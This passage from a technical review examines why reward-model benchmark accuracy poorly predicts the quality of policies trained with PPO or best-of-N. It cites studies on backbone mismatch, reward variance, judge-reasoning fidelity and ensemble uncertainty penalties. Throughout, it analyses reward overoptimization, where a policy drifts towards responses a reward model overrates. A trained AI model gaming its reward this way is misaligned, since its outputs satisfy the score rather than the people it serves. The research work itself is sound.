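The negative correlations arise because the 14 models form two groups, so they are not evidence that accuracy harms a policy. Nine were built on Tulu 3 models, as the policy was, and trained on data that included the Tulu preference data, whose prompts PPO also used. Their benchmark scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, but their PPO results range only from 59.5 to 60.7, and the correlation between the two is −0.26. The other five had a different backbone or different training prompts. They scored higher on the benchmark, between 65.8 and 72.6, but produced worse policies, with PPO results between 54.5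 and 58.5.

Malik and colleagues trained seven of the 14 models with the same learning rate and a single pass over the data, so those seven differ only in backbone and training data.

| Backbone | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0, 58.9 | 53.6, 53.0 | 59.5, 60.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
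| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6, 72.1 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

Changing the backbone from Tulu to Llama Instruct lowered the PPO result by about 3.5 points with the Tulu data and 5 points with both datasets. Both backbones come from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 model and differ only in later training. Leaving out the Tulu data lowered the result by about 2 points.

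The Llama-based reward models are the best of the 17 at best-of-16, where they judge responses from the same Tulu model that PPO starts from. They can therefore evaluate the policy's initial responses well, so the problem must arise during training. The policy may drift towards responses that these reward models overrate, or the scale of their rewards may fit the KL penalty badly. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with the penalty's weight lowered from 0.05 to 0.0325, and the gap remained. This change is equivalent to multiplying the rewards by about 1.5, so the result rules out only a small mismatch in scale.

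One recommendation is that developers copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own policy's starting model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. Tests of distributional models call for the same caution. If a distributional and a point-estimate model have different backbones, a difference between the policies trained with them may come from how well each reward model matches the policy rather than from the form of its output.

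### Why selection finds the errors

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared reward models' accuracy with policy regret, which is how far a trained policy falls short of what training on the true reward could have achieved. The relationship was weak, and reward models of similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality.

Part of their explanation is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Suppose the true quality of a policy's responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the reward model adds an independent normal error, also with standard deviation 1. The reward model then ranks 75% of pairs of responses correctly. The highest-scoring of 16 responses has an expected score 2.5 above average, but its expected true quality is only 1.25 above average.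 The remaining 1.25 is error, because choosing the highest score favours responses with positive errors.

In this example, more samples still help, but only half as much as the scores suggest. Quality falls with more samples only if the largest errors are more extreme than the largest real differences. This was true of the earlier reward model with 96% pairwise accuracy, which scored a single wrong response above all the others. Pairwise accuracy counted that error only once for each pair it affected, but best-of-32 selection picked the wrong response because it had the highest score, so best-of-32 accuracy was zero.

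Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller ones on its labels, and optimised policies against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original policies, the large model's score in best-of-N selection followed

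R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α describes how fast quality rises at first and β how fast the errors catch up. For reinforcement learning the form was d(α − β log d), with different constants.

Suppose the true score under best-of-N sampling is d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N. One reward model has α = 1 and β = 0.25, and another has α = 0.9 and β = 0.2. At N = 16, where the KL divergence is 1.8, the first model gives the higher true score, 0.90 against 0.85. At N = 10,000, where the KL divergence is 8.2, the second leads by 0.94 to 0.81. Someone who chose between them using a test with 16 responses per prompt would therefore pick the worse model for use at N = 10,000.

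Frick and colleagues chose 32 responses per prompt for PPE partly because they expect PPO to shift the policy about as far as best-of-32 sampling does. But the KL divergence of best-of-32 is at most 2.5, and PPO can go beyond that if it runs longer or with a weaker penalty.

### Reward variance: an accurate model can be a slow teacher

A reward model that makes no ranking errors can still train a policy badly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses a policy is likely to produce. Such a model has low reward variance, meaning that its scores vary little across the policy's responses to one prompt. Reward variance is unrelated to the spread that a distributional model predicts for a single response.

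Suppose a prompt has three possible responses whose true ranking, from best to worst, is A, B, C. The policy produces A and B about half the time each and almost never produces C.

| | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.0001 |
| Reward model 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 0.16 |

In policy-gradient training, the push towards A is proportional to the probability of A, times the probability of B, times the difference between their rewards. With both probabilities at 0.5, this is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 for reward model 1 and 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20 for reward model 2. Reward model 2 is less accurate, but its push towards A, the better response, is 40 times as strong.

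The KL penalty makes the difference permanent. The best policy under the penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(r/λ), where r is the response's reward and λ is the penalty's weight. With λ = 0.2, reward model 1 raises the share of A from 50% to 52%, and reward model 2 raises it to 98%.

Multiplying all of reward model 1's scores by 40 would fix the problem on this prompt. But the same factor would apply to every prompt, and the scores on other prompts may already be far apart. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) divides rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt. This solves the problem of scale but also magnifies meaningless differences between near-identical responses.

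Suppose another policy mostly produces B and C. Reward model 1 gives it a clear signal by scoring the better response 0.49 higher, while reward model 2 pushes it towards the worse one. Which reward model is better for training therefore depends on the policy, as Razin and colleagues also showed. This may partly explain why the reward model's family matters, though Malik and colleagues did not measure reward variance in their PPO runs.

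Low reward variance does not affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. Here, best-of-N would always pick A over B with either reward model. A benchmark could test for low variance by scoring several responses from the policy that a developer intends to train, since a fixed set of responses from other language models cannot reveal it.

### Checking a judge's reasons

Generative judges write down their reasons, which gives another way to evaluate them besides accuracy. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a Qwen3-8B policy with each of two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differ by less than a point on three benchmarks. Rewards rose in both runs, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got worse at its actual tasks.

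The judges differed in how often they were right for the wrong reason. In one illustration, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and a judge prefers the better answer for its bullet points rather than its empathy, which is what makes it better. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair and then check whether the judge's explanation contained the same decisive point. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices failed this check, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

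The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which both the choice and the reasons pass. It predicted the trained policies' average result far better than accuracy did.

| Test set | Accuracy | Fidelity score | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity score, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

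The first two columns are the published correlations. Lai and colleagues don't state how many judges these cover, but the correlations fit seven, the six in their results table plus RRM-32B, with an average of about 54.8 for its policy. The last two columns are calculated from those six alone. Without RRM-32B, accuracy becomes a fairly good predictor, and the fidelity score's advantage shrinks to between 0.09 and 0.27. With only six models, gaps of that size could easily be due to chance.

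The contrast between 0.37 and 0.95 comes mostly from one failed training run. The judge in that run, RRM-32B, is the only one of the seven not built on Qwen3, the policy's model family, so the failure could be another case of the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found. Two of the other six judges were trained to raise the fidelity score, and both produced better policies than judges of the same size trained only to choose correctly. This supports the link between fidelity and policy quality more directly than the correlation does.

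The method also has a limited reach. A reward model that outputs only a number or a distribution gives no reasons to check.

### One set of rankings, four correlations

A benchmark can look predictive under one correlation measure but not under another. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models, given two responses of good general quality, prefer the one that meets a particular user's stated needs. They ranked six reward models by accuracy, then by their results in best-of-16 selection and in PPO. Both methods used a small Qwen2.5 policy, and a language model checked each response against the user's needs.

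| Reward model | Rank by accuracy | Rank in best-of-16 | Rank in PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork V2 8B | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| InternLM2 20B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The least accurate model comes second in both best-of-16 and PPO. Ma and colleagues report four measures of agreement. Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) is 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO, and rank-biased overlap is 0.57 for both. Weighted Kendall correlation is 0.34 for best-of-16 and 0.48 for PPO, and Spearman correlation is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO.

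The NDCG of 0.92 looks impressive because of how the metric is calculated. NDCG gives the best model in use a value of 63, the next 31, then 15, 7, 3 and 1, and discounts a model's value more the lower the benchmark ranks it. With six models, a random order scores 0.70 on average and an exactly reversed order scores 0.50. Any order with the right model on top scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are reversed. The 0.92 here therefore shows little more than that the benchmark identified the best model, which a random guess does one time in six.

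Spearman correlation gives all ranks equal weight. About a third of random orderings of six models would produce a correlation of at least 0.26, and about a quarter would produce at least 0.37. Ma and colleagues argue that the rankings are reliable because each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs. That sample size makes each model's score precise, but it does not show whether a seventh model would fit the pattern.

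NDCG is relevant for someone who only wants to download the best model, but judging whether a three-point gain in accuracy is worth having requires a correlation over many models.

The PPO results also show overoptimization or instability. Ma and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero, and a different penalty could easily have changed the ranking. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model improved best-of-16 results in all three subject areas, but PPO with this model cut the policy's score from 0.123 to 0.007 on arts questions and from 0.138 to 0.009 on society questions. The score on lifestyle questions rose from 0.148 to 0.214.

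### Using uncertainty to avoid bad choices

If overrated responses are the reason selection and training go wrong, a reward model that also estimates how uncertain its scores are could help. Developers have tried subtracting the uncertainty from the reward, using a cautious summary of the reward distribution, and leaving uncertain cases undecided.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with ensembles in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using Gao and colleagues' set-up with a large reward model as the ground truth. They scored each response by either the lowest reward from any ensemble member or the mean reward minus a multiple of the variance between members. Compared with a single reward model, these scoring rules almost eliminated overoptimization in best-of-N and improved results by up to 70%. In PPO, they reduced overoptimization, and adding a small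 KL penalty prevented it.

Suppose three ensemble members score an overrated response 9, 2 and 1, and a sound response 3, 3 and 2. The overrated response has the higher mean, 4.0 against 2.7, but the sound one has the higher minimum, 2 against 1. The cautious rule of ranking by the minimum picks the sound response because only one member makes the mistake. If the members gave the overrated response 9, 8 and 9, no rule based on their disagreement would catch it. *Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of errors but did not end it, because members often made the same errors.

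As in the accuracy comparisons, a single reward model is a weak baseline for an ensemble, and the plain mean of the same members' scores is a fair one. If the scores aren't centred, the member with the lowest arbitrary constant added to its scores may always have the lowest score, so taking the minimum reduces the ensemble to that one model.

Dorka used the quantile model QRM for risk-aware training, replacing the mean reward with the exponential rule described earlier. The resulting policy produced fewer extremely bad responses than one trained on the mean. The value of this result depends on who scores the responses, because a policy trained to avoid QRM's low quantiles will tend to avoid responses that QRM scores low, whether or not people dislike them. Risk-aware training usually also lowers average quality somewhat, so comparisons should report the average alongside the lower tail.

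Sun and colleagues subtracted a penalty based on PURM's uncertainty from the reward during PPO. The policy kept improving for more training steps and reached a higher maximum win rate than with ordinary or ensemble reward models. PURM's mean rewards also differ from those of the baselines, so part of the gain may come from better means rather than the penalty. Running PURM with the penalty set to zero separates the two effects. The maximum win rate also overstates what a developer can expect without evaluating the policy repeatedly during training to find the best stopping point.

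Wang and colleagues used the diffusion model's uncertainty to reject 30% of cases, which produced the gains of about 7 points on RMB's best-of-N items described earlier. Those gains are relative to the same model's score on all items, and someone still has to decide the rejected cases.

### Which uncertainty metric should predict a gain

None of these experiments shows that a better score on an uncertainty metric leads to a larger gain in use. Each compares one method with a few baselines. To test this, researchers would have to measure calibration or error detection for many reward models, use them all in the same way, and correlate the scores with the results in use. *RewardUQ*, the broadest comparison of uncertainty metrics, did not include such tests in use.

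PPE comes closest to testing whether calibration predicts results in use, because it includes a Brier score. Across the nine trained policies, the correlation between this score and Arena ratings is −0.06, calculated from the published scores. Lower Brier scores are better, so a useful one would have a clearly negative correlation. However, PPE calculates the score on predictions of which of two language models ranks higher overall, rather than on the probability that a person prefers one response to another. The correlation therefore provides almost no evidence about the calibration of preference probabilities.

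A single metric is also unlikely to predict every kind of gain. Take the earlier reward model that is wrong on 10% of familiar questions and 40% of Fortran questions, with equal numbers of each. Suppose its uncertainty is 2.0 for every response to a Fortran question and 0.5 for every other response. Its AUROC for detecting errors is then 0.70. If developers send the Fortran questions to a stronger judge, the reward model's accuracy is 90% on the half it still handles, compared with 75% on all the questions.

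If a reward model's uncertainty depends only on the prompt, subtracting it from the rewards changes neither the best-of-N winner nor the optimal policy. For example, all responses to a Fortran prompt might lose 2.0 points, while all responses to any other prompt lose 0.5. A penalty can help only if the uncertainty differs between responses to the same prompt and is higher for the overrated ones.

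An AUROC calculated over pairs from many prompts is a reasonable test for a system that rejects or reroutes uncertain cases. For a system that penalises uncertainty, a suitable test is whether, among many responses to the same prompt, as in PPE's correctness data, uncertainty is higher for wrong responses with high rewards than for correct responses with similar rewards. Averaging the results over prompts would indicate whether a penalty could help.

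To test whether an uncertainty penalty helps by identifying unreliable scores, researchers can shuffle the uncertainties among the responses to each prompt and repeat the selection or training. Shuffling preserves the mean rewards and the typical size of the penalty, so any gain that remains does not come from knowing which scores are unreliable. The comparison should also include a point-estimate model with its KL penalty tuned as carefully as the uncertainty penalty, since both penalties keep the policy away from unusual responses.

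The number of reward models in a study matters as much as the metric. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, a study needs about 29 reward models, and for a correlation of 0.7 it needs about 14. With nine, as in PPE's experiment, the true correlation has to be above 0.8 for the same chance of detection. Best-of-N studies can include enough reward models without much compute, because all of them can score the same stored responses. PPO requires at least one training run per reward model, and more if the penalty is tuned.
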